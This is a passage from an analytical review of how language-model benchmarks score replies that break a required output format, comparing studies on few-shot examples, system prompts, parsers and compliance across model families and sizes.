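An evaluator can use the bounds to test whether one ranking is enough. Model X certainly has higher content accuracy than model Y on the test questions if X's strict score exceeds Y's strict score plus Y's share of format failures. If X has an S of 0.78 and an F of 0.99, and Y has an S of 0.72 and an F of 0.90, X doesn't pass this test because Y's content accuracy could be as high as 0.82. The evaluator can then read both models' failed replies, or publish the ranking under both a strict and a lenient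 rule.

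## Whether worked examples make models keep to the format

The easiest way to fix badly formatted replies is to put a few solved examples before the question. If examples reliably produced bare answers, strict accuracy would almost equal content accuracy, and evaluators could score strictly without marking many correct answers wrong. If examples work for only some models, strict scoring still penalises the others for their formatting as well as for what they don't know.

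*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) shows that worked examples can reverse which of two models scores higher. On MMLU-Pro, with replies scored by exact match and options labelled with letters, Llama 3.1 70B scored 25.3% without examples and Llama 3.2 3B scored 31.7%. With three examples, the large model scored 41.0% and the small one 25.5%. When the options were labelled with digits, the large model led by about 21 points even without examples, so the small model's lead with letters came from better formatting.

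### What an example can convey

Suppose a prompt about prime numbers begins with two examples, "15, answer 0" and "13, answer 1". These show what 0 and 1 mean. They also show that an answer is either 0 or 1, with nothing after it.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested which of these matters by replacing the answers in the examples with random ones from the same set of labels, so a prompt might contain "15, answer 1". Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy barely fell. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall layout, all of which an example with a wrong answer shows just as well.

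This makes it plausible that examples make models keep to a format, but the evidence is indirect. Min and colleagues used likelihood scoring, so no model in their tests could break the format. They measured how well models chose among the allowed labels and didn't test whether a model generating freely would write one of them.

Later work found that the answers in the examples matter more than this result suggests. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models examples with every label flipped. Small models mostly ignored the flipped labels, while large ones followed them and got the answers wrong. Instruction tuning made models rely more on what the label words normally mean, so an instruction-tuned model may copy from examples less readily than a base model.

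Base models seem to copy the format of worked examples well. In Hugging Face's comparison of three versions of MMLU, every prompt had five examples, and base models such as LLaMA and Falcon apparently almost always answered with a letter.

### Three examples and twenty models

Lim and Lim tested 20 instruction-tuned open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote each multiple-choice question in three versions, with letters, digits or Roman numerals as option labels, and instructed the models to respond with only the label. They then repeated the test with three solved examples before each question.

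The table gives the average compliance rate on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

| Labels | No examples (%) | Three examples (%) | Models that rose | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.8 | 99.4 | 14 | 5 |
| Letters | 51.2 | 58.2 | 11 | 9 |
| Roman numerals | 44.1 | 56.1 | 12 | 8 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Lim and Lim concluded that examples alone cannot make a model keep to a format, and titled their discussion of accuracy "The Ineffectiveness of Few-Shot Learning".

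Most of the failures were digits given in place of letters, rather than long explanations. When asked for a bare letter, Qwen 2.5 3B gave one in only 7.1% of its replies, but it gave either a letter or a digit in 96.9%, so about nine replies in ten were digits. Examples cut the share of digit replies from about 76% to 12% for Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen 2.5 0.5B still answered in digits more than nine times out of ten even with examples.

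A person or a lenient parser could read "3" as option C, but many MMLU-Pro questions have numerical answers, so "3" might also be the text of another option. If digits are accepted, 13 models average above 80% compliance on the letter and Roman versions without examples, and 15 do with examples. If digits are not accepted, those counts fall to seven and six.

Lim and Lim also deleted the text of the options on MMLU, leaving only "A. B. C. D." A model that always picked a valid label would be right about 25% of the time by chance. The 17 models in this test averaged 23.3% with digits, 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals. Dividing by 25 gives a rough compliance rate of 56% for letters and 52% for Roman numerals, close to the rates in the main test. Some of these failures may have been sensible, though, because a model that replied that the options were missing would have scored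 zero.

The instruction itself helped some models and harmed others. When Lim and Lim removed it from the letter version of MMLU, accuracy fell by 36.0 points for OLMo 2 32B and by 32.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and by 10.0 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

### Large changes that cancel out

The averages conceal very different results for individual models. These are compliance rates on MMLU-Pro, in percent:

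| Model | Letters, no examples | Letters, three | Roman, no examples | Roman, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0 | 79.1 | 9.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.2 | 71.0 | 16.5 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 34.4 | 56.3 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.2 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.7 | 74.4 | 99.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 97.0 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 94.9 |

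When the labels were letters, worked examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 64 points and lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's by 17. Qwen 2.5 14B's score rose when the labels were Roman numerals, so whether examples help or hurt can depend on the labels even for a single model.

Lim and Lim used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats each model as one observation. It ranks the changes by size, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the rises and the falls separately. With letters, the ranks of the rises total 116 and those of the falls total 94. If examples had no general tendency to help or harm, each total would be around 105. The size of a change affects the result only through its rank, so Llama 3.1 8B's rise of 64 points gets rank 20, only four above Qwen 2.5 14B's fall of 17 points.

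On the published compliance rates, the test gives p-values of about 0.7 for letters, 0.08 for Roman numerals and 0.02 for digits. (A p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if examples had no tendency either way.) After the usual correction for three comparisons, none is below 0.05, which agrees with Lim and Lim's report. The p-value is lowest for digits because most models improved slightly, although the average gain was only 0.6 points. It is highest for letters, where some models changed enormously in opposite directions.

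The test supports only the conclusion that these 20 models did not reliably improve as a group. It doesn't show that examples have no effect. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the margin of error on one model's compliance rate is at most about one percentage point. The changes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B are far too large to be due to chance, although a different set of examples might have produced different changes.

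The average gain for letters is also a poor guide to what a typical model would do. All of it comes from three models, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The other 17 models fell by 0.9 points on average, and the median change among all 20 was almost zero.

A model's compliance without examples predicts fairly well whether examples will raise or lower it. Eight models complied with the letter format more than 80% of the time without examples. With examples, their average fell from 92.1% to 87.5%, and six of the eight got worse. The average of the other 12 rose from 24.0% to 38.6%. The first group had little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why its average fell.

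With worked examples, Qwen 2.5 14B's strict accuracy with letters fell from 52.5% to 46.6%. Bad formatting can account for that loss, since accuracy among compliant replies rose from roughly 54% to 58%. But examples can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to format. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with digits dropped from 39.4% to 25.8% when it was given examples, even though it complied almost perfectly with and without them. An evaluator who adds examples to fix the format should therefore check that they haven't made the answers worse.

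### Family and size

Larger models kept to the format more often in some families but not in others. Without examples, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models (up to 3 billion parameters) wrote a valid letter in at most 14.1% of their replies, while the four larger ones (7 billion and up) did so in at least 84.7%. The order was nearly reversed in the Llama family. The models with 1 and 3 billion parameters wrote a valid letter in about 90% of replies, while the standard 8-billion and 70-billion models ranged from 15.0% to 32.2%.

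Training evidently matters too. Mistral 7B went from 24.8% in version 0.1 to 34.4% in version 0.2 and 69.3% in version 0.3, with no change in size. A medical version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was at 68.8%, far above Llama 3.1 8B. Both OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 32 billion parameters, were above 96%.

Lim and Lim also compared five of the instruction-tuned models with their base versions, with and without examples. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the accuracy gap between label styles in only five. They take this as a sign that the preference for digits comes from pretraining.

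### How far to trust the low compliance rates

Lim and Lim compressed the models' weights to 4 bits to fit them on one graphics card, which can make a model less capable. The compression doesn't explain why examples helped one model and harmed another, because they compressed each model the same way with and without examples. The uncompressed models might comply with the format more often.

The three models with 70 billion parameters or more were tested on only 5% of the questions, about 600 from MMLU-Pro, so the margin of error on a compliance rate is up to four points. This is much smaller than the gains of 36 and 55 points that the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models made with letters.

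The Phi-3 results are harder to accept. Phi-3 mini complied with 97.1% of requests for a digit but only 0.01% of requests for a letter, or about one reply in 12,000. It rarely wrote a bare digit instead. The model may have failed so uniformly because it always added something to the letter, such as the text of the option, and exact matching would reject all such replies. A parser that accepted a leading label might have ranked the model near the top. Phi-4, a later model from the same developer, nearly always kept to the format in Schiekiera and colleagues' word-association study. The 11 models that "rose" with letters also include the two Phi-3 models, which gained only 0.02 and 0.01 points.

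It is also surprising that Llama 3.3 70B wrote a digit about two thirds of the time when told to respond with only the letter. The prompt may be the cause. Instruction-tuned models are usually trained with a chat template, a set of markers that shows where the user's message begins and ends. The paper doesn't mention one, and its prompts end with "Answer:", a style suited to base models. If the researchers left the markers out, the results may understate how well these models follow instructions in normal use.

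The paper's accuracy figure of 53.09% for Llama 3.3 70B with Roman numerals and no examples is almost certainly an error, because only 16.50% of the model's replies complied with the format and only exact matches could score. The same figure appears as Llama 3.1 70B's score with digits. The range the paper gives for Llama 3.3 70B implies a score of about 14.3% with Roman numerals. If that is right, examples raised the model's accuracy by about 29 points, whereas the paper reports a fall of 10. The accuracy results for Roman numerals therefore understate the benefit of examples.

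### Five examples on clinical text

A much larger study found that examples usually help. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks, such as sorting patients by diagnosis or extracting drug names, using real clinical text in nine languages. The prompt described the output format and added "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". In a second condition, the models also received five randomly chosen examples. A reply was valid if it followed the required format and a script could extract the result.

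Worked examples raised the valid-response rate of 81 of the 95 models. The number of models above 80% rose only from 88 to 91, because most were already near 100%. The weakest models gained the most. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model based on Llama 3, went from 56.1% to 95.7%.

Several models appear in both studies, which makes the contrast sharper:

| Model | Lim and Lim, letters: none → three examples (%) | Wu and colleagues: none → five examples (%) |
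|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.8 → 80.2 | 62.6 → 95.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.2 → 85.7 | 93.6 → 98.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0 → 79.1 | 84.4 → 98.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.2 → 71.0 | 98.8 → 99.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 14.1 → 14.2 | 91.6 → 99.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.1 → 10.0 | 95.2 → 98.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.7 → 74.4 | 90.4 → 99.1 |

All seven models improved on the clinical tasks and ended above 95%, but three of them got worse in Lim and Lim's test. These models' low compliance with a request for a bare letter is therefore not fixed.

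The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Wu and colleagues gave more examples, and they presented them to chat models as earlier turns of a conversation, so each prompt contained what looked like the model's own past replies in the right format. Their scripts may also have accepted replies with some extra text, which exact matching would reject. The clinical study is the better guide to whether examples usually make replies readable by a program, because it covers far more models and tasks. It gives less assurance that examples make models reply with only the answer.

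Examples also made some models worse on the clinical tasks. Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell from 88.3% to 66.9%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 fell from 91.5% to 76.5%. Both were trained to write out long reasoning, which may clash with examples that show only an answer. But OpenThinker3-7B, another reasoning model, rose from 80.3% to 89.1%.

In a third condition, Wu and colleagues gave no examples and asked for a detailed step-by-step analysis before the result. The valid-response rate fell for 62 models. Most of the drops were small, such as GPT-4o's from 99.2% to 98.7%, but BioMistral-7B, a medical model, fell from 90.6% to 24.4%. A longer reply gives a model more chances to break the format before it reaches the answer.

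Better formatting explains only part of the score gains from worked examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro's valid-response rate barely moved, from 99.4% to 99.7%, yet its overall score rose from 43.8 to 55.5. It had almost no format failures to fix, so the gain must have come from something else, such as seeing how a dataset's annotators applied their labels. The scoring method also reduced the penalty for invalid replies. On tasks with a fixed set of labels, Wu and colleagues replaced each one with a random label, which was sometimes correct.

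In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025), Zahran, Fouda and colleagues tested eight models on Arabic tasks such as detecting signs of depression in social media posts. Examples consistently improved performance, and on tasks with more than two classes they multiplied GPT-4o Mini's accuracy by 1.58 on average. One such task separates depression, depression with suicidal thoughts, and neither. An example there shows both how to write the label and where the annotators drew the line between classes, so here too a rise in accuracy doesn't show whether the model learned the format or the annotators' distinctions.

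The study's comparison of prompts is more directly relevant to format. On the same kind of task, a structured prompt beat a less structured one by an average of 14.5%. Zahran and colleagues attribute the effect of prompt design mainly to models following instructions less well. Rewriting the instruction may therefore provide some of the benefit evaluators hope to get from examples.

### A system prompt instead of examples

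In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) directly compared giving models an instruction with giving them examples. They were preparing to run 53 models on 56 benchmarks and wanted to avoid examples, because results can depend on which ones an evaluator picks and in what order. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) had shown that GPT-3 tends to favour labels that are common among the examples or come last.

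Desai and colleagues tested their prompts on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that models sort into toxic ("True") and not toxic ("False"). They gave the small model Phi-3.5 mini zero, two or four examples, and ran each version with and without a system prompt that told the model to respond only with "True" or "False".

Without the system prompt or examples, almost no reply was readable. Examples greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. With the system prompt, nearly every reply complied even without examples, and adding them made little difference to compliance or accuracy.

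The examples also changed the model's verdicts. Half of the examples were labelled True, whereas only 10.8% of the comments in the dataset are True. Without the system prompt, the model's answers moved towards an even split as the number of examples grew. A model that answered True for half of the comments would be wrong on at least 39.2% of them. Exact-match accuracy still rose with the number of examples because more replies became readable, so accuracy alone would not have shown this shift.

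Matching the dataset's true proportions would take about eight False examples for every True one, which is more than most prompts contain. It also requires knowing the proportions in advance. With the system prompt, the verdicts stayed largely stable regardless of the number of examples, so a clear instruction seems to have prevented most of the bias.

The experiment tested one small model on one task with two labels, so the result may not hold for other models or tasks. The system prompt contained the format instruction, so the experiment shows the value of giving an instruction but provides little evidence about where to put it. Lim and Lim's models also had an explicit instruction, but about half of their replies to the letter version still failed.

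Desai and colleagues left examples out of their main runs. Several of their benchmarks came from HELM, which supplies examples, and kept HELM's limit of 25 tokens per reply. That is enough when examples have taught a model to skip its introduction, but without them some models used up the limit on an explanation before they reached the answer.

In another benchmark, bAbI, the instruction called for a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction and wrote "West" scored zero, and 47 models got all 52 questions wrong. One example with a two-word answer would have shown them the format the scoring program required.

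## How compliance varies with model family, size and type

Several studies from 2026 suggest that even strong models break output formats. Strict and lenient parsers can therefore give them different scores, so the dispute over scoring rules doesn't seem to be fading as models improve. Larger models usually produce fewer replies that a parser can't read, but some of the largest still put right answers in the wrong form, and others write out their working when the prompt asks for the answer alone. A model's family and the task seem to matter at least as much as its size.

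### One closing line, 36 models

The widest comparison is in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), which tested 36 open instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks. Six benchmarks were multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, four required finding an answer in a passage, and five were mathematics problems without answer options.

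The prompts had no worked examples. Models could reason first but had to end with the line "Final answer: X", where X was the option letter, the exact words from the passage or the computed solution. Replies could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

A text pattern extracted whatever followed the colon on this line. The scoring code compared that text with the reference answer, using exact matching for option letters, ROUGE-L (a measure of word overlap) for passages, and a program called Math-Verify for mathematics. A right answer could therefore lose credit because the pattern didn't find the line or because the extracted text didn't match the reference.

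Another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, judged whether each reply was right, given the question and the reference answer. Eleven people also labelled replies, and their 3,212 labels agreed with the model's 97.5% of the time. A third of the 80 disagreements involved replies that could reasonably be marked either way, and in another 19% the human had misread something. Errors at this rate are too rare to explain gaps of 20 points or more, unless nearly all of them involved replies from a few models.

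### Replies without the required line

The table shows how often the parser found no answer, as a plain average over the benchmarks in each group.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Passages (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 14.2 | 36.8 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3 3B | 22.0 | 21.2 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 7.8 | 6.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 2.4 | 0.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 4.9 | 0.3 | 50.7 |
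| Gemma-3 27B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

On multiple-choice questions, the largest model had a lower failure rate than the smallest in eight of the 11 families. The exceptions were Apertus (1.8% at 8 billion parameters and 6.3% at 70 billion), OLMo-3 (6.9% at 7 billion and 11.7% at 32 billion) and Qwen-3, whose rates were low at every size.

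However, small size alone doesn't make a model fail. The smallest model in the study, SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, left out the line in about 98% of its multiple-choice replies, and EuroLLM 1.7B left it out in 66% to 99%, depending on the benchmark. But Qwen-3 0.6B, about a third of EuroLLM's size, almost never left it out.

Two of the five mathematics benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard competition with only 30 questions a year, so 60 questions determine two fifths of the mathematics average. Qwen-3 32B failed to follow the format on 50.0% and 43.3% of the AIME questions but on at most 6.3% of the questions in any other mathematics set. Many of its AIME failures were probably unfinished solutions that hit the length limit before the closing line. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues don't count these separately, so the failure rates for hard mathematics combine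 formatting errors with cut-off replies.

The length limit can't explain most of Llama-3 70B's failures. The parser found no answer in 100% of its replies on AIME, 92.1% on MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and 25.4% on the much easier GSM8K. Its average failure rate is still 41.4% without AIME. Given the same prompt, the smaller Llama-3 8B failed on 18.5% of MATH and 1.2% of GSM8K.

Most of the 70B model's unreadable replies were correct. On MATH, 71.5% of all its replies were correct but had no readable final line, which lowered its score by 71.5 points. These replies made up 78% of its unreadable ones. The share of unreadable replies that were correct was about 95% for the same model on GSM8K, but only about 40% for Qwen-3 32B on MATH.

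When a model solves the problem but leaves out the line, it has usually finished its work, so a habit from training seems the most likely cause. Llama-3 70B may have learned to end mathematical solutions with a different set phrase, though the paper includes no example from this model that would confirm this. The same model almost always wrote the line for multiple-choice questions and passages, so the omission is specific to mathematics.

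### Replies that the parser could read but not match

Parsing failures are the smaller problem for many models. The next table compares the scores from the text pattern and the reference labels and splits the difference by cause. The last column shows how many places a model moved among the 36, averaged over the benchmarks in the group.

| Model and task | Difference in score | From parsing | From matching | Change in rank |
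|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | up 3.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B, multiple choice | −7.0 | −0.6 | −6.3 | up 0.7 |
| Qwen-3 14B, multiple choice | −19.3 | −0.7 | −18.6 | down 13.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | up 4.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B, passages | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
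| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |

Qwen-3 32B wrote a readable final line in about 98% of its multiple-choice replies but lost 23.8 points. It fell almost 18 places because the text on that line often failed to match the reference letter. The paper doesn't list what Qwen wrote, but "Final answer: C) 14 metres" would fail to match if the code compared everything after the colon with "C".

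The prompt asked for only the letter, so a reply that includes anything else breaks the format, even if the parser can find an answer in it. A low rate of parsing failures therefore doesn't imply a high compliance rate. The clearest case is SmolLM2 1.7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The parser found an answer in essentially every reply, yet the model's score was 79.2 points too low.

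Among Qwen-3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, larger models lose more points on multiple choice. The trend doesn't hold across all sizes, since the 0.6B model lost 20.8 points. If larger models were better at following formats, we would expect these losses to shrink instead.

Some of the other matching losses look more like faults in the scoring. In one printed example, Falcon-3 7B ends its reply with "Final answer:" followed by 45 in a typeset box. The code marked the reply wrong, although the reference answer is 45. Most of the larger models lost between 15 and 30 points on MATH in this way. Because the loss was widespread, it changed the order of the models much less than the uneven losses on multiple choice did. Gemma-3 27B, for example, lost 29.0 points and moved up one place.

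Gemma's results on passages are harder to assign to one cause. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute losses of this kind mainly to wordy answers that technically follow the format but overlap too little with a short reference answer. A model that quotes a whole sentence when two words would be enough has arguably ignored the request for the exact words that answer the question, but its answer is still correct.

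As a remedy, the researchers trained a small classifier on about a million labelled replies to judge whether an answer is right. Its results also show how much of the error comes from matching. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the reference labels.

| Task | Text pattern only | Classifier for unreadable replies | Classifier for all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
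| Passages | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

The classifier was trained on labels from the same model that supplied the reference labels, which gives it an advantage here. Even so, using it only where the pattern found nothing achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain on multiple choice. An evaluator who uses a second model only for unreadable replies, as M-GATE does, would leave most of these errors uncorrected.

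### Models that follow half of the instruction

A model may follow one instruction about the form of its answer and ignore another. This happened often in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much models gain from writing out their reasoning. For the comparison answers without reasoning, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without working, inside `\boxed{}`.

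The main group was 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, with reasoning mode turned off in those that allowed it. On average, 43% of their replies to GSM8K questions ran past 16 tokens, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. A language model judge classified 63% of the long replies as containing at least one real step of reasoning, and most of the others as just adding text, such as a restatement of the question.

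Qwen4-Max, a closed commercial model from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy in the study on both mathematics benchmarks, but it ignored the ban on showing working more than most models did. Even with its reasoning mode off, it gave long replies to 76% of the questions on each benchmark, and all 80 of the long replies that the judge read contained reasoning. Its strict accuracy on GSM8K was still 94.9%, so it must have put its answer in the box nearly every time.

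Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, did the reverse, writing the bare answer without the box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies on GSM8K. The answer was typically three tokens long. Most of the parsers described earlier would have read these replies, but this study's strict rule accepted only a boxed answer. The model's strict accuracy was 11.4% and its content accuracy 40.2%.

The model could box its answers. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, its strict and content scores on GSM8K were almost the same, at 96.8% and 97.0%. The request for a direct answer apparently led it to leave out the box.

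Ariel and colleagues tested five other large open models in the same way. The table shows four of them beside Qwen3.5-122B, all asked to give only the answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of logic and language tasks.

| Model (total parameters) | Long replies, GSM8K (%) | GSM8K: strict / content | BIG-Bench Hard: strict / content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (8.9 billion) | 0.5 | 23.7 / 24.0 | 51.3 / 52.4 |
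| Llama 3.1 70B (70 billion) | 41.4 | 54.1 / 56.4 | 49.7 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (125 billion) | 0.3 | 11.4 / 40.2 | 50.0 / 65.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (552 billion) | 9.7 | 70.7 / 71.2 | 46.6 / 71.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) | 0.3 | 55.7 / 56.5 | 61.6 / 64.8 |

The smallest of these models has the smallest gap between strict and content accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard. DeepSeek's model lost half a point to formatting on arithmetic and 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard. Even when the evaluators supplied the start of the answer box, its strict score on BIG-Bench Hard was 19.8% and its content score was 65.8%. For example, it often put the option letter in bold or angle brackets, or gave the option's text without its letter. Human raters checked 215 replies from the study that only the content rule had marked correct, and agreed with that rule on 98.1% of them.

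Models can also score higher by ignoring an instruction not to show their working. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the long replies were right 38.0% of the time, but the same models scored 17.7% on the same questions when the evaluators began the answer for them and stopped them after 16 tokens. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a similar drop. Their models averaged 73.6% on GSM8K when they could reason before the final line, and 43.1% when told to write only that line. A strict rule that checks only for the box therefore favours models that ignore the rest of the instruction. An evaluator who wants answers without visible reasoning also has to limit the length of the reply.

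Compliance in this study was also easy to change. With five solved examples in the prompt, the average share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and strict compliance on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 56.0% to 99.0%. This effect was far larger and more consistent than the one Lim and Lim found for bare letters. However, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.7 points on average, presumably because the models had stopped working out the answer first.

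### Wrong field names and empty lists

Longer structured replies can fail in more ways. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, asked five models to extract facts such as sample sizes and statistical methods from 52 scientific papers. Models had to return a JSON list under a given field name, usually "answers". In one condition, the prompt contained all the papers from a scientific field. In the other, the model handled one paper at a time and then merged the results.

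Tan and colleagues repaired malformed output before scoring, but they also counted the failures beforehand:

| Model | All papers at once: failures | Of these, empty lists | One at a time: failures | Of these, empty lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 130 (2.3%) | 0 | 7 of 130 (5.4%) | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 390 | 0 | 0 of 390 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (229B) | 8 of 390 (2.1%) | 7 | 12 of 390 (3.1%) | 0 |
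| Qwen3.5-122B | 40 of 390 (10.3%) | 39 | 162 of 390 (41.5%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66 of 390 (16.9%) | 66 | 255 of 390 (65.4%) | 15 |

The paper concludes that compliance rises sharply with size within a family. The Qwen figures for one paper at a time support this, but cover only two models. The typical failure was a wrong field name, such as "result" or "data", and the larger model used such names less often.

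The figures for all papers at once are weaker evidence because they count empty lists as formatting failures. An empty list under the right field name is valid JSON in the requested form. It means the model found nothing, which is usually a wrong answer but not a formatting mistake. If empty lists are excluded, the smaller Qwen model has no failures in this condition and the larger one has a single failure, so there is no longer an apparent effect of size on formatting.

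Model size is a poor predictor of compliance across families. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, made no formatting errors, while a Qwen model four times as large got the field name wrong in two fifths of its merged outputs. GPT-5.4, the only closed model, complied almost fully.

Gemma's perfect record doesn't extend to every Gemma model in every format. The older Gemma-3-4B almost never produced a readable box in BenchHub's Korean tests, but it wrote a readable "Final answer:" line for nearly every English multiple-choice question in the 36-model study.

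Here too, a model could do the task well despite formatting errors. After the repairs, Qwen3.5-122B had the best score of the five models, 63.0, on matching study populations with their locations one paper at a time. Gemma 4 scored 45.0. A strict parser would have rejected much of Qwen's output because of a field name that a few lines of code can correct.

### Questions that are too hard for the model

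A compliance rate also depends on how hard the questions are. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, and asked how many there were. The system prompt was "Return only one integer with no words, punctuation, or explanation." Dai and Fan left the output unconstrained to see how models failed.

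Each model counted the items in a row that grew by one item at a time. Its counts were almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and no model got past 627. Beyond its limit, a model often gave answers that were off by a constant amount or guessed a round number. Failures to answer with a single number began among these guesses.

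Compliance began to fail where the models could no longer do the task. The task and the instruction were the same throughout, so a change in format can't explain the failure. This pattern supports the earlier worry that accuracy measured only on compliant replies may leave out the hardest questions. It also means a compliance rate measured on easy questions may be too high for difficult ones.

Ariel and colleagues found a related pattern in mathematics. They rated each question's difficulty for a model by the percentage of other models that got it wrong without room to reason. Each additional ten percentage points raised the odds of a long reply by about 11%. In the 36-model study, Ministral-3 8B included the final line in every reply on ARC-Easy but left it out of 25.0% of replies on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though some of those replies may have hit the length limit.

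Most format failures don't lower the counting scores, because the parser used the last-number rule. A reply failed for its format alone only if it contained no readable number.

### What changes along with size

None of these studies isolates the effect of size, because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways. For example, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models belong to a later release than the first Llama 3 models, and the largest SmolLM model belongs to a newer generation than the other three. Ariel and colleagues note that architecture and numerical precision also changed between their larger models, and they do not estimate a trend with size.

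Training probably matters more than size. In the 36-model study, the four models of about 8 billion parameters had very different changes in multiple-choice score. Llama-3 8B lost 23.3 points to the text pattern, Ministral-3 8B lost 7.6 and Qwen-3 8B lost 7.0, while Apertus 8B gained 0.9. Lim and Lim's results also suggest that training matters more, since successive versions of Mistral 7B differed greatly in compliance despite being the same size.

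Quantisation, which compresses a model's weights, is hard to rule out as a cause of these failures. Lim and Lim also used it. Both studies that tested Qwen3.5-122B used an 8-bit version, and the model had trouble with the required wrapper in both. But it wrote the box reliably when it reasoned first, so compression can't have destroyed its ability to write it. Running the same model at two levels of precision on the same prompts would test whether quantisation matters.

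The chat template may also help explain why solved examples worked so much better in the newer study. Ariel and colleagues used each model's own chat format, which Lim and Lim may not have done. The required formats and the models also differed between the studies.

Reasoning modes introduce a different failure, in which the model never reaches an answer. With the built-in mode switched on and a limit of 30,720 tokens, the four Qwen3 models that Ariel and colleagues tested ran out of space on at most 0.1% of GSM8K questions. Newer models in the same family did much worse:

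| Model | Replies cut off, GSM8K (%) | Accuracy, reasoning mode (%) | Accuracy, asked to reason step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1 | 96.5 | 94.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.9 | 74.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.2 | 55.3 | 96.3 |

These are school arithmetic problems, which the newer Qwen models were clearly able to solve. The software always picked the most probable next token, which can make a model get stuck repeating itself and may have caused some of the overruns. An evaluator who saw only the scores in the middle column would think the newer models were worse at arithmetic.

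In the counting study, 16 models with reasoning on used up their budget of 8,192 tokens. Quadrupling the budget increased the number of items they could count by a median of only about a dozen, and ten of them still used it all. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer allow users to switch reasoning off.

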